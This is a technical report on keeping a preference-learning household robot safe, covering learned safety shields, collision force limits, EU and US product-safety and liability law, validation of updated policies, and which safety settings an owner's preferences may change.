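A position paper sets two requirements for a robot in an unfamiliar situation. Protection validity means that the limits in force still express the safety requirement, given the present scene and what happened earlier. Protection viability means that the robot can still satisfy those limits. The paper argues from hypothetical cases and other researchers' results, and reports no new experiments.

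In one case, a robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, then leaves for another job before it finishes rinsing the cloth. Later, somebody asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so no paint shows, and the task log may list it as cleaned. The rule against using a dirty cloth is correct, but the robot no longer has reliable evidence about whether this cloth is dirty. Tsai and colleagues propose attaching the restriction to that particular cloth and lifting it only after the robot has checked that the cloth is clean. Similarly, if the robot notices the tangled lamp cord and leaves to do something else, the restriction on moving the lamp should still apply when it returns, because leaving has not made the lamp safer to move.

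Stopping can fail the viability requirement. In an experiment the paper cites, a Franka arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its software did not account for the liquid's motion, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When it did, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. If a tea robot walking at 0.8 metres per second took the same times to stop and braked evenly, the gentler stop would need about 6 centimetres more. The extra distance is small, but the robot has to start braking earlier, and it can do so only if its software has registered that the mug is full.

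If a person steps out too late for the robot to stop gently, Tsai and colleagues want it to prioritize avoiding the person over limiting the spill. That priority makes sense if the robot is carrying cold water. With freshly made tea, a slow bump could do less harm than a hard stop that throws the tea over somebody, so the robot's maker would have to compare the two injuries for the actual load and speed.

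Refusing to continue a task can also be unsafe, because a robot that stops while delivering a hot drink is still holding the drink. The paper counts an unfinished task as safe only if it ends in a stable state without harm, for instance with the mug on a table away from people.

### Whether a learned shield can enforce a hard limit

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their safety filter lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the safety values can all contain errors. Training the classifier better cannot fix this alone. Mootz and colleagues prove that if an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another, but both situations have the same latent state, any filter that uses only that state and the action will be wrong about one of them.

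The opposing view is that a learned shield can enforce a limit with a known probability. Mootz and colleagues prove that if a calibrated filter has a reliable backup action, the probability that the system leaves its recoverable states in one step is at most the chosen value. The proof requires the dangerous actions used for calibration to resemble those the robot will propose later. Their experiment used random actions for calibration, and they leave extending the result to a planner's actions for future work.

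Even when the proof applies, the risk adds up over time. If the tea robot's policy proposes one dangerous action a day and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one in five weeks is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. Lowering the limit on the miss rate to 1 in 1,000 would require at least 999 recorded dangerous actions for calibration. A stricter filter also blocks more safe actions. The best of the three designs blocked 28% of them at a limit of 0.2% and 16% at a limit of 2%.

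A learned shield can enforce a hard limit, since it overrides the policy however much the owner would have liked the result. But the boundary it enforces is learned, so it may be in the wrong place.

A maker can base the speed, distance and force limits on direct measurements and use the learned shield for harms that are harder to measure, such as spilling. The shield should then be able to add restrictions but not remove them. For example, if it classifies a mug as empty, the robot should keep to the limits for a full one until it has weighed the mug in its hand.

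## What product-safety standards and laws require of a robot that keeps learning

Before selling a tea robot with speed limits and a shield, its maker needs evidence that these safeguards work. Product standards describe how to gather that evidence, and laws determine how much of it is compulsory. Both developed around machines whose behavior changes little over years of use. But a robot that learns from its owner's comparisons may no longer use the policy that its maker tested.

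### From a list of hazards to a tested product

A product standard is a document in which experts agree on what makes a design safe and how to test it. Following one is usually voluntary, but in the European Union, authorities presume that a product built to an officially recognised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Most machine standards follow the same procedure, which for the tea robot would go roughly like this:

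1. The maker describes what the robot is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, for example by letting a child ride on its back.
2. The maker lists the hazards. The robot could hit someone, fall on them, trap their fingers or scald them.
3. For each hazard, the maker estimates how severe the injury could be and how likely it is.
4. The maker reduces the risks in a fixed order. It first tries to design the hazard out, then adds protective measures, and finally warns users about whatever risk remains.
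5. The maker tests whether the measures work. This is validation.

A lid on the cup removes much of the danger of scalding by design, whereas a shield is a protective measure. Since the order is fixed, a maker can't leave out a practical lid just because the manual warns about hot tea.

Protective measures whose failure could increase a risk, such as slowing down near people, are called safety functions, and each needs a reliability target. In its draft standard for service robots, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bases the target on the severity of the injury, the probability of the dangerous situation and the chance that a person could avoid it. A sleeping guest can't dodge a spill, so a robot that carries tea needs a stricter target for its speed control than a robot that carries socks.

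Engineers often express the target as a performance level from a to e, defined in the standard ISO 13849-1. At level d, a function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If 10,000 tea robots each worked one hour a day, they would work a total of 3.65 million hours a year. A speed control that only just met level d could fail dangerously three or four times a year across all the robots, though not always with somebody nearby.

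A learned shield would have trouble meeting such a target. In the earlier example, the policy proposed one dangerous action a day and the shield missed 2% of them. For a robot that works one hour a day, that is one miss every 50 hours, or 20,000 times the ceiling for level d. The comparison is rough because performance levels mainly describe faults in control systems, and a network can misread an image without having a fault. Still, the gap is another reason to keep the basic speed and force limits separate from anything learned.

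### The standard for home robots

The main international standard for home robots is ISO 13482 (2014), which covers what it calls personal care robots. ISO is preparing a second edition with a wider scope. The draft that national standards bodies voted on in autumn 2024, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in homes and businesses. It excludes toys, medical devices, cleaning robots that have their own standards, and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour. In June 2026, ISO listed the revision as a final draft awaiting formal approval. It does not appear to have published it since, so the 2014 edition still stands.

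The ISO contents list for the draft includes several clauses that apply directly to the tea robot, covering collisions, instability while carrying loads, extreme temperatures, and "autonomous decisions and actions". Another clause covers mental stress, so a maker has to at least consider harms like frightening the child in the earlier example.

The 2014 edition mainly covers human safety but includes domestic animals and property where appropriate. The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and doesn't mention animals or property. A maker could therefore follow the new standard closely and still sell a robot that steps on a cat's tail or breaks a vase, unless the law or the maker's own risk assessment covers those harms.

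The draft defines dangerous contact without numbers. It defines a hazardous force or speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk, and allowed contact as any contact the manufacturer permits. These definitions can cover very different robots, but manufacturers still need figures, and the best-known ones come from factories.

### How hard a robot may hit somebody

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision incorporated the requirements for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, from ISO/TS 15066 (The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025)). ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, sets limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. The pressure limits draw on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the participants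 first felt pain.

The force limit is lower when the robot traps a body part against something than when it briefly knocks a person and leaves them free to move away. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kilograms) for trapping and 280 newtons for a brief knock.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring. In a collision, the energy of the robot's motion relative to the person compresses the spring, so

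½ × μ × v² = F² / (2k)

Here v is the speed of the collision, F is the largest force, and k is the stiffness of the body part. The effective mass μ combines the moving mass of the robot with that of the body part:

μ = 1 / (1/m_robot + 1/m_person)

Solving for speed gives

v = F / √(μ × k)

Suppose the tea robot weighs 30 kilograms, like NEO, and all of that mass moves when it walks. ISO/TS 15066 gives a person's chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass of the two bodies is then about 17 kilograms, and the force of a collision reaches the 280-newton limit at 0.43 metres per second. The force would be about 520 newtons at 0.8 metres per second and about 920 newtons at NEO's walking speed of 1.4 metres per second.

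| Part of the body | Limit if trapped (N) | Limit for a brief knock (N) | Highest speed for a 30 kg robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 0.43 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 0.53 |
| Hand or finger | 140 | 280 | 1.33 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 260 | 0.23 |
| Face | 65 | none given | none |

These speeds are calculated for this example and leave out the robot's padding. If a soft cover halved the stiffness of the collision, the limit for the chest would rise to about 0.6 metres per second. A hard edge would lower the limit, because it concentrates the force on a small area and can exceed the pressure limit before the force limit. The robot may walk faster when nobody is close, provided it slows to these speeds before it can touch anyone.

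Factory limits are an imperfect guide for robots in the home. They are meant for healthy adults, and ISO/TS 15066 gives no limit for a brief knock to the face, though a toddler's face is at about the height of a robot's hand. The service robot draft borrows data on people's approach speeds and body dimensions, and it requires makers who use the figures to consider whether they suit elderly people and children.

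In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned its leaders that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company gutted a safety plan it had shown to investors. Figure denied the allegations and said it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The complaint does not describe an injury to a customer, but if the refrigerator allegation is true, the robot exerted far more force than any of the limits above would permit.

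### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. The tea robot weighs 30 kilograms and would fall, along with the hot drink it is carrying, onto anyone in front of it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and allows it to trigger protective movements. A maker can also use an operational stop, which leaves the motors powered, as long as the robot monitors and maintains the stop. The tea robot could therefore put down its mug, crouch and hold still, but its balance control would then be part of the safety system and have to keep working during the emergency.

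The American company Agility Robotics designed its Digit 5 humanoid to stop or sit down when someone comes too close. Earlier models had to work behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) nonetheless describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines. Agility's chief business officer said that "the path to getting to the home is through industry".

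ISO has been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. It would not cover household robots, though engineers could use its tests on them. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, names safety standards among the main obstacles to wider use of humanoids, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

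### What European machinery law requires of learning

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Shops may keep selling robots that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before that date. The regulation protects people and, where appropriate, pets and property, so its scope is wider than that of the ISO draft.

The regulation covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and several of its requirements affect a robot that learns:

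- The maker's risk assessment must include hazards from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve, if they are foreseeable when it goes on sale.
- The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in that assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
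- It must always be possible to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for one year. Logs of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five.

The ban on hazardous changes expressly includes the learning phase, so a maker can't excuse a dangerous trip by saying the robot was still learning what its owner likes. The ban applies whether the owner changes a safety limit directly or the robot changes it after a series of preference comparisons. But it doesn't forbid learning. If every speed from 0.3 to 0.6 metres per second is safe, the robot may adjust its speed freely within that range.

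The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* also requires an outside body to assess six categories of product, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A shield that kept learning in the home would fall into this category, but a policy that learned its owner's favourite speed would not, provided that a separate system ensured safety. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the category includes a shield that the maker trained with machine learning and then froze.

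It is also unclear whether the Machinery Regulation covers home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so the answer may depend on whether a humanoid that does chores counts as a household appliance. One annex of the ISO draft matches it to the regulation's requirements, which suggests that its writers expect the regulation to apply to at least some service robots. If a court decided that the regulation did not apply, the maker would still have to meet the EU's general rules on consumer product safety, which treat a product's ability to learn as one factor in judging whether it is safe.

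### AI rules moved into machinery law

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on the makers of high-risk AI systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed these duties by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems, the duties begin on 2 December 2027.

The amendment also stopped most of these duties from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must take account of risk management, data governance, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, among other things (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026). According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French organisation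 that works on occupational risks, a machine maker will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the change removes AI safety components from strict rules designed for them. The strength of this objection depends on what the Commission writes, since the amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Makers can sell robots under the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months before the AI requirements apply. The postponement causes this gap, which would exist even if machinery had not been moved.

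Under the amendment, AI used only for convenience or user assistance does not count as a safety component, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. The tea robot's software for learning how fast someone likes their tea served could fall into either category, depending on whether anything else limits the robot's speed. If nothing does, a mistake in that learning can scald a guest. With an independent speed cap, the same mistake would at worst delay the tea or annoy the owner. Keeping preference learning separate from the safety limits could therefore reduce the maker's legal duties as well as the danger.

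### Who pays when learned behaviour hurts somebody

Safety law mainly governs what a maker does before and during sale, while liability law determines who pays after an accident. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

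Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product, but not if it comes from software or updates within their control. According to the directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

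If the tea robot learns over three months to take corners tightly and then scalds a visitor, the maker could not escape liability simply by proving that the robot took corners widely on the day of delivery. The visitor can claim even if they never bought the robot or answered its comparison questions. The directive also covers damage to private property and medically recognised psychological harm. A broken vase or lasting trauma in a child could therefore count, but an ordinary fright probably would not.

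The owner's part in the learning could complicate a claim, because the maker might argue that the owner kept choosing trips that cut corners. That argument is weak if the robot offered those trips, and it should be even weaker against a visitor who had no say in them.

### The American position

Unlike the EU with its Machinery Regulation, the United States has no federal law that sets out how makers of home robots must assess learning before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall when a product proves dangerous, and companies must promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Injured people can also sue under state law. Most of the legal pressure on makers therefore comes from the prospect of a recall or a lawsuit.

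Makers can also seek certification to voluntary standards such as UL 3300, which covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment, including consumer robots. A certificate can reassure shops and insurers, but it applies only to the design the laboratory examined.

Medical robots face stricter rules. Powered leg exoskeletons for medical use are prescription devices, and their makers must provide software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that these requirements make it hard to give every patient an individually learned policy. The requirements don't apply to a tea robot with no medical purpose, though it may be heavier than an exoskeleton and may work near people who never agreed to use it.

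### Three ways to keep the tests valid

Validation gives evidence about the version of the robot that the maker tested. Suppose a laboratory runs the tea robot through 3,000 trips without harm, and the maker ships it. The owner then answers 15 comparisons, and the software adjusts the policy after each one. The robot is now using its sixteenth policy, but the laboratory tested only the first.

The simplest approach is to freeze the safety functions. The maker validates the speed cap, the force limit and the shield, then prevents learning from changing them, while the rest of the policy can still adapt. This fits the Machinery Regulation well, and the maker does not have to predict what each owner will prefer.

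Leaving the shield unchanged doesn't keep the total risk constant, however, because learning can change how often the robot relies on it. Suppose the shield fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the original policy needs it once a day, it should fail about once every 27 years. If the policy learns to move quickly toward people and needs the shield 50 times a day, the average time between failures falls to 200 days. The maker should therefore monitor how often the shield intervenes and suspend learning if the number rises.

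A second answer is to **approve a bounded range of settings**. The maker tests the robot throughout a range of speeds and clearances, and the robot may choose any combination within that range as it learns. Six speeds and ten clearances make 60 combinations, so testing each on 50 trips would take 3,000 trips. The robot can then adapt to its owner's preferences without using settings the maker hasn't tested.

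This works for two settings but not for a whole network. Ten settings with six values each already have about 60 million combinations. Testing only the extremes would save time, but the worst behaviour may lie between them, as when the tea spilled at some speeds but not at a faster one. Laboratory results may also not hold on the owner's slippery floor.

Since 2022, American medical device law has let makers ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a plan for future changes to a device, including how they will test them. Changes that follow the plan do not need a new application. An exoskeleton maker could in principle use such a plan to define a range of gaits. No equivalent exists for home robots, but the Machinery Regulation's risk assessment covers a machine's foreseeable evolution and could serve a similar purpose.

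The third answer is to **repeat validation for each update**. This suits offline learning, because the maker can rerun its tests before release and withdraw the update if something goes wrong. It also allows larger improvements than a fixed range would. But if 10,000 owners each received a personal update every month, the maker would have to validate 120,000 policies a year. Automated tests in simulation could handle that many, but simulators are least reliable at modeling some of the things that matter most here, such as spilled liquid.

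Live learning in the home leaves no time for full validation between trips, so a maker who wants live learning has to depend on the first two answers. The most practical arrangement is probably to freeze the safety functions, let the robot adapt to preferences within a tested range, and repeat the validation whenever the maker changes the shared policy. Someone would still have to decide what belongs in the range, including whether owners may relax any limits.

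### Serving many owners with a few policies

Kim, Lee and colleagues propose a method called PREC to reduce the number of policies that need validation. It sorts people into a few groups with similar tastes and trains one policy for each group, rather than one for everybody or one for each person. The maker chooses the number of groups.

PREC learns in four stages:

1. A network studies recordings of motion from all users and learns to predict how each movement changes the robot's state. It does not see anyone's preferences at this stage, so mistaken answers can't affect it.
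2. Each user labels short recordings as good or bad. The software starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best explains their labels.
3. It refits each reward model to the labels of its own group, while giving a small weight to everyone else's. This stops a model with only two or three users from fitting their mistakes too closely. The software then reassigns the users and repeats the process.
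4. It trains one policy on each finished reward model, using the existing recordings.

The last stage involves no physical exploration, but the policies can only draw on recorded behaviour.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking machines with 30 scripted users. The users differed in how much they cared about three qualities, such as stability, saving energy and a regular gait. Each user labelled 50 or 100 recordings, depending on the machine. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 on a measure of how well the groups matched the users' true preferences, where 1 is the best possible, and the best alternative scored 0.27. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62.

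When the labels contained no mistakes, three or five policies satisfied users more on average than a single policy or a separate policy for each of the 30 users. They also did better for the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Individual policies did worse because 50 or 100 labels were too few to learn one person's taste reliably, while pooling similar users gave each reward model more data.

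On a scale from 0 to 1, the least satisfied 30% of users still averaged only 0.17 on a simulated four-legged walker, compared with 0.57 on another machine. An owner with unusual tastes may therefore find that none of the approved policies suits them.

Sharing a few policies among many users could greatly reduce the testing needed for validation. By the earlier calculation, a maker needs 2,995 harmless trips to show with 95% confidence that a policy's chance of harm per trip is below 1 in 1,000. Validating 10,000 personal policies this way would take about 30 million trips, compared with about 15,000 for five shared ones. Kim and colleagues argue that fewer policies would reduce the burden on makers, but they did not measure any reduction or put a policy through validation. They leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

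PREC also doesn't ensure that its policies are safe. It groups users by what they like, so a group that enjoys fast deliveries could produce a policy that rushes past people. The maker would have to test that policy near children and guests as well as the owners who chose it. Once the policies had passed, a new owner could answer a few questions and receive one of them. If the owner's tastes later changed, the robot could switch to another without using a policy the maker hadn't validated.

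## Which safety settings an owner's preferences may change

A maker who has tested a range of speeds and distances still has to decide who can change its limits. Suppose the tea robot may walk at up to 0.6 metres per second near people and must stay at least 0.4 metres away from them, and its owner picks the faster, closer trip in almost every comparison. The software could use these answers to choose a speed within the range or to widen the range.

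Makers have four broad options:

- **A weight in the reward.** The software subtracts points for near misses, and the owner's comparisons help to set how many.
- **An adjustable margin.** A shield checks every command, but comparisons can change the shield's settings.
- **Fixed limits.** Comparisons choose among the speeds and distances the maker has approved, and cannot change the limits.
- **Tighten-only limits.** Comparisons can make the limits stricter for this household, but never looser than the maker's.

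| Design | Owner keeps choosing faster, closer trips | Owner keeps choosing slower, wider trips |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the reward | The robot speeds up and accepts a near miss if it gains enough speed | It slows down, but may still pass close when that saves enough time |
| Adjustable margin | It approaches people as fast as the new shield settings allow | It starts slowing down farther away |
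| Fixed limits | It uses the whole range, up to 0.6 m/s and down to 0.4 m | It usually keeps well away, but may pass at 0.4 m to avoid a long detour |
| Tighten-only limits | Same as fixed limits | It never exceeds the owner's lower speed or enters the owner's wider distance |

### A weight that the user can turn down

With a weight on near misses, a large enough gain in speed still outweighs them, as described earlier. But weights make a robot's behaviour easy to adjust. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to control how a walking humanoid, the Booster T1, responds when somebody pushes or pulls it.

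The user sets one weight for following commands and another for yielding to force, and the two add up to 2. Yielding means walking in the direction of the push, at a speed proportional to its force. During training, the software drew the weights at random and gave them to the policy as an input, so one network learned the whole range and the user can change the weights while the robot walks. Leng and colleagues had users set the weights directly, but software could also infer them from comparisons.

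A pull of about 10 newtons moved the real robot when all the weight was on yielding. When the robot ran a policy trained only to follow commands, moving it took more than 25 newtons, and often more than the 30 the gauge could measure. In simulation, the researchers also pushed the robot for one second in every five. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which it stayed upright.

| Policy | 30 N push | 40 N push | 50 N push |
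|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to follow commands | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| All weight on commands | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| Equal weights | 100% | 85% | 50% |
| All weight on yielding | 100% | 100% | 50% |

So the yielding robot was easier to move and no more likely to fall. But an owner who cares only about getting tea quickly could set the weight on yielding to zero, and a child trying to push the robot away would then meet more resistance. Nguyen and colleagues argue more generally that a preference that changes how hard a robot pushes can be a safety problem if it is wrong. They like using weights as inputs because people can easily inspect and reverse them, which helps once someone has noticed the mistake.

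### Doubling one number in the shield

An adjustable margin sounds safer because the shield stays on. How much safer depends on which of its settings the owner can change.

The shield described earlier lets the robot use up its remaining distance h at a rate of at most α × h, where α is the rate constant. For a robot of mass m walking straight at somebody who is standing still, the highest permitted speed and the energy of its motion are

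v = α × h

energy = ½ × m × v² = ½ × m × α² × h²

Doubling α therefore doubles the speed and quadruples the energy. In the earlier example of a person standing 1.0 metre away, raising α from 1 to 2 per second lets the robot approach at 1.2 metres per second instead of 0.6. The 30-kilogram tea robot's energy then rises from 5.4 joules to 21.6. That energy goes into a collision if the person steps forward or the camera has misjudged the distance.

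In theory, the robot stays 0.4 metres away with either value of the rate constant. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) explains that a high rate constant lets a robot approach quickly but then requires it to stop late and hard, which its motors may be unable to do. A low rate constant makes the safety constraint easier to satisfy but can prevent the robot from moving near obstacles even when it would be safe. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a robot arm that must avoid a person's head and hands.

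Suppose the tea robot walks at 1.4 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 0.98 metres to stop. With α at 1, the shield starts to slow the robot 1.8 metres from the person, which leaves enough room to stop. With α at 2, it starts at 1.1 metres, and the robot stops 12 centimetres away. With α at 5, it starts at 0.68 metres, and the robot hits the person at about 0.8 metres per second. An owner who compared these settings when nobody was in the way would mostly notice how quickly the robot delivered the tea.

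### The quadruped whose user tuned its shield

Cosner and colleagues carried out the most direct test of an adjustable margin. Their robot was a Unitree A1, a four-legged machine about the size of a dog, which had to walk between obstacles to a goal. Its shield had four adjustable settings:

- α is the rate constant.
- φ allows for legs that do not follow the commanded speed exactly.
- a allows for a fixed amount of error in measuring where the obstacles are.
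- b allows for further measurement error, and its effect grows with the size of the walking and turning command.

When the robot walks straight at an obstacle without turning, the shield's condition reduces to

speed ≤ α × h − φ − a − b × speed

A larger α makes the shield more permissive, and a larger value of any other setting makes it stricter. The researchers set a range and a step size for each, which gave 13,310 combinations. Learning then ran in rounds:

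1. The software picked three combinations, at random in the first round.
2. The robot tried each one.
3. The user compared the results and labelled each combination safe or unsafe.
4. The software updated its estimate of how much the user would like other combinations, discarded those it expected to be unsafe, and picked three more by Thompson sampling.

To keep the calculation manageable, the software considered only combinations it had already tried and those near a random line through the current favourite. It discarded combinations by the same rule as in the exoskeleton study, with a confidence parameter of −0.5. If the software's errors are normally distributed, this rule admits combinations with up to a 31% chance of being unsafe. Cosner and colleagues accepted this risk because they regarded an unsafe trial as undesirable but not catastrophic. They argued that any positive values for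 the four settings give the robot some protection against error.

The user completed 30 rounds in simulation, where the software misplaced the obstacles by 10 centimetres, then seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass. These rounds included 120 trials, 30 of them on the real robot. For comparison, the researchers used the theory to calculate a worst-case setting strict enough to support the safety proof. The last column of the table, calculated for this report from the condition above, gives the distance from the shield's boundary at which a robot walking straight at an obstacle would have to stop.

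| Setting | α | φ | a | b | Stops short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0651 | 0.485 | 28 cm |
| Preferred in simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 37 cm |
| Preferred indoors | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 25 cm |
| Preferred outdoors | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 10 cm |

With the worst-case setting, the simulated robot stayed safe but made no progress towards the goal. With the preferred settings, it walked between the obstacles, and the final preferred setting also worked with other arrangements of obstacles. The worst-case setting doesn't look especially strict in the last column, so b probably caused the lack of progress. Its value of 0.485 penalises turning as well as walking, which leaves the robot little freedom to steer around obstacles.

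The preferred settings worked because they did not have to meet the conditions for the proven safety guarantee. The search capped b at 0.05, about a tenth of the worst-case value, so no series of comparisons could have reached the setting with the guarantee. Indoors, the user's preferred setting had b at zero, which removes one of the protections meant to make unsafe trials tolerable. Cosner and colleagues acknowledge relaxing the guarantee and report "only minor safety violations" in simulation.

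The move outdoors is more worrying for a home robot. The rate constant rose to 5, the highest value the researchers allowed, and the allowance for imperfect legwork fell from 0.6 to 0.1. In the study's theory, the distance a legwork error can carry the robot past the boundary is inversely proportional to the product of these two settings. The same error could therefore carry it almost five times as far with the outdoor settings as with the indoor ones, even though a legged robot is more likely to slip on grass than on a laboratory floor. The user was satisfied after nine outdoor trials, but nine are too few to show the benefit of a larger allowance.

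This was reasonable in the experiment, because the robot walked at no more than 0.3 metres per second and the obstacles stood still. A tea robot moving at 0.6 metres per second would carry four times as much kinetic energy per kilogram, and the people around it would be moving too. Cosner and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work. Their method seems well suited to engineers who tune a shield before sale, because the maker can validate the chosen setting and then freeze it.

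Janwani and colleagues criticised the study for not formally accounting for the robot's motor limits. As a result, the shield might find no command that satisfies its condition, and the robot could follow an unsafe path. In the study's quadruped experiment, the researchers counted such moments as unsafe and capped the robot's speed. In Janwani and colleagues' design, the driver's preferences affect only the choice among safe backup manoeuvres. The network made this choice correctly 97% of the time in training.

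In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), by contrast, a person who sees the robot doing something unsafe corrects its direction, and the software immediately changes the safety constraint itself. This is useful when nobody can write the boundary down, but a mistaken correction also changes what the robot treats as safe. No published study appears to have repeated the quadruped experiment among moving people.

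### Limits the owner can choose within or tighten

In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) let users set a preference within fixed limits. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to hug people, shake hands and help somebody stand up. Users can set the maximum force the robot should apply, from 5 to 15 newtons. A low setting suits hugging someone or handling a balloon, and a high one gives firmer support.

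The researchers chose the range by comparing it with ISO/TS 15066. If all 15 newtons fell on a contact area of 0.25 square centimetres, the pressure would be 60 newtons per square centimetre, half the limit for the chest. Over the area of a hug, the range corresponds to 3–9 kilopascals, compared with less than 7 for a child's soft hug and about 18 for a strong one.

The limit is only approximate. In training, software scaled back the force in a reference motion whenever it exceeded the setting, and the network learned to imitate that motion. The real robot exceeded its setting by 1–3 newtons. At 18 newtons, the pressure on the same small patch would be 72 newtons per square centimetre, still well below the limit for the chest, so the researchers left enough room for the error. A maker who set the top of the range exactly at the injury limit would leave no room for it.

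Prabhakar and Billard (2022) propose something closer to tighten-only limits in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*. A user watches a robot perform a task, such as tossing objects to people, and labels its motions safe, risky or unsafe. Software learns a personal safety filter from the labels, which can work alongside the robot's existing filters. The same person may want different filters for pouring water and for wiping a table. As people get used to the robot, they can relabel old motions to relax their own filter.

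For the tea robot, combining the maker's limits with the owner's takes only two rules:

clearance = the larger of the maker's minimum and the owner's minimum

speed limit = the smaller of the maker's maximum and the owner's maximum

An owner can set the robot's clearance to 1.0 metre, but if the owner later changes it to 0.2 metres, the robot will use the maker's minimum of 0.4 metres.

Bystanders, including guests who have never answered a preference comparison, could add caution in the same way by pressing stop. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people only have to stop the robot when a run becomes unsafe. Software uses these stops to train a warning system that catches a chosen fraction of future errors and switches the robot to a backup mode.

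Loosening a robot's safety settings requires more authority than tightening them. Tsai and colleagues note that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request and a warning label may all reach a robot as language, but the robot should not give them equal authority. They propose giving the robot its task and its safety requirements through separate inputs, with a check on who may change the requirements. A guest could then ask for something from an off-limits room without giving the robot permission to enter it. Under tighten-only limits, the owner could remove restrictions a guest had added, but could not loosen the maker's limits.

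Tightening a safety setting can also cause problems. If the owner demands 1.2 metres of clearance and a guest is standing in a narrow hallway, a robot carrying hot tea can't get past and has to wait there. It might also swing away from the owner and pass closer to the dog. The maker should test the strictest settings as well as the loosest.

### Checking each change before the robot uses it

Whichever design the maker picks, the policy changes as the owner answers. Nguyen and colleagues propose a rule for deciding which changes a robot may adopt, which they call admissible updates. It has five layers:

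1. **Trust region.** Each change must be small enough to detect and reverse.
2. **Verification gate.** The software tries the new version in a simulator or world model first.
3. **Monotonicity.** The new version must not do worse on any protected safety measure, such as stopping distance with a full mug.
4. **Alignment check.** The robot's goals must still match what its owner and operator intend.
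5. **Human envelope.** People can pause learning, restore an earlier version, and lock parts of the system, including hard safety rules.

A trust region alone would not stop a slow drift, because small updates can add up to a large change. If each monthly update may raise the tea robot's speed near people by 0.05 metres per second, that speed could go from 0.6 to 1.2 metres per second in a year, which would quadruple the energy of a collision.

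Monotonicity should catch this, but only if the maker chooses the right baseline. Suppose a test permits a 5% increase in the rate of near misses to account for measurement noise. If the maker compares each version only with the one before it, 12 updates could raise the rate by 80% (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). Comparing every version with the one the maker originally validated limits the total increase to 5%.

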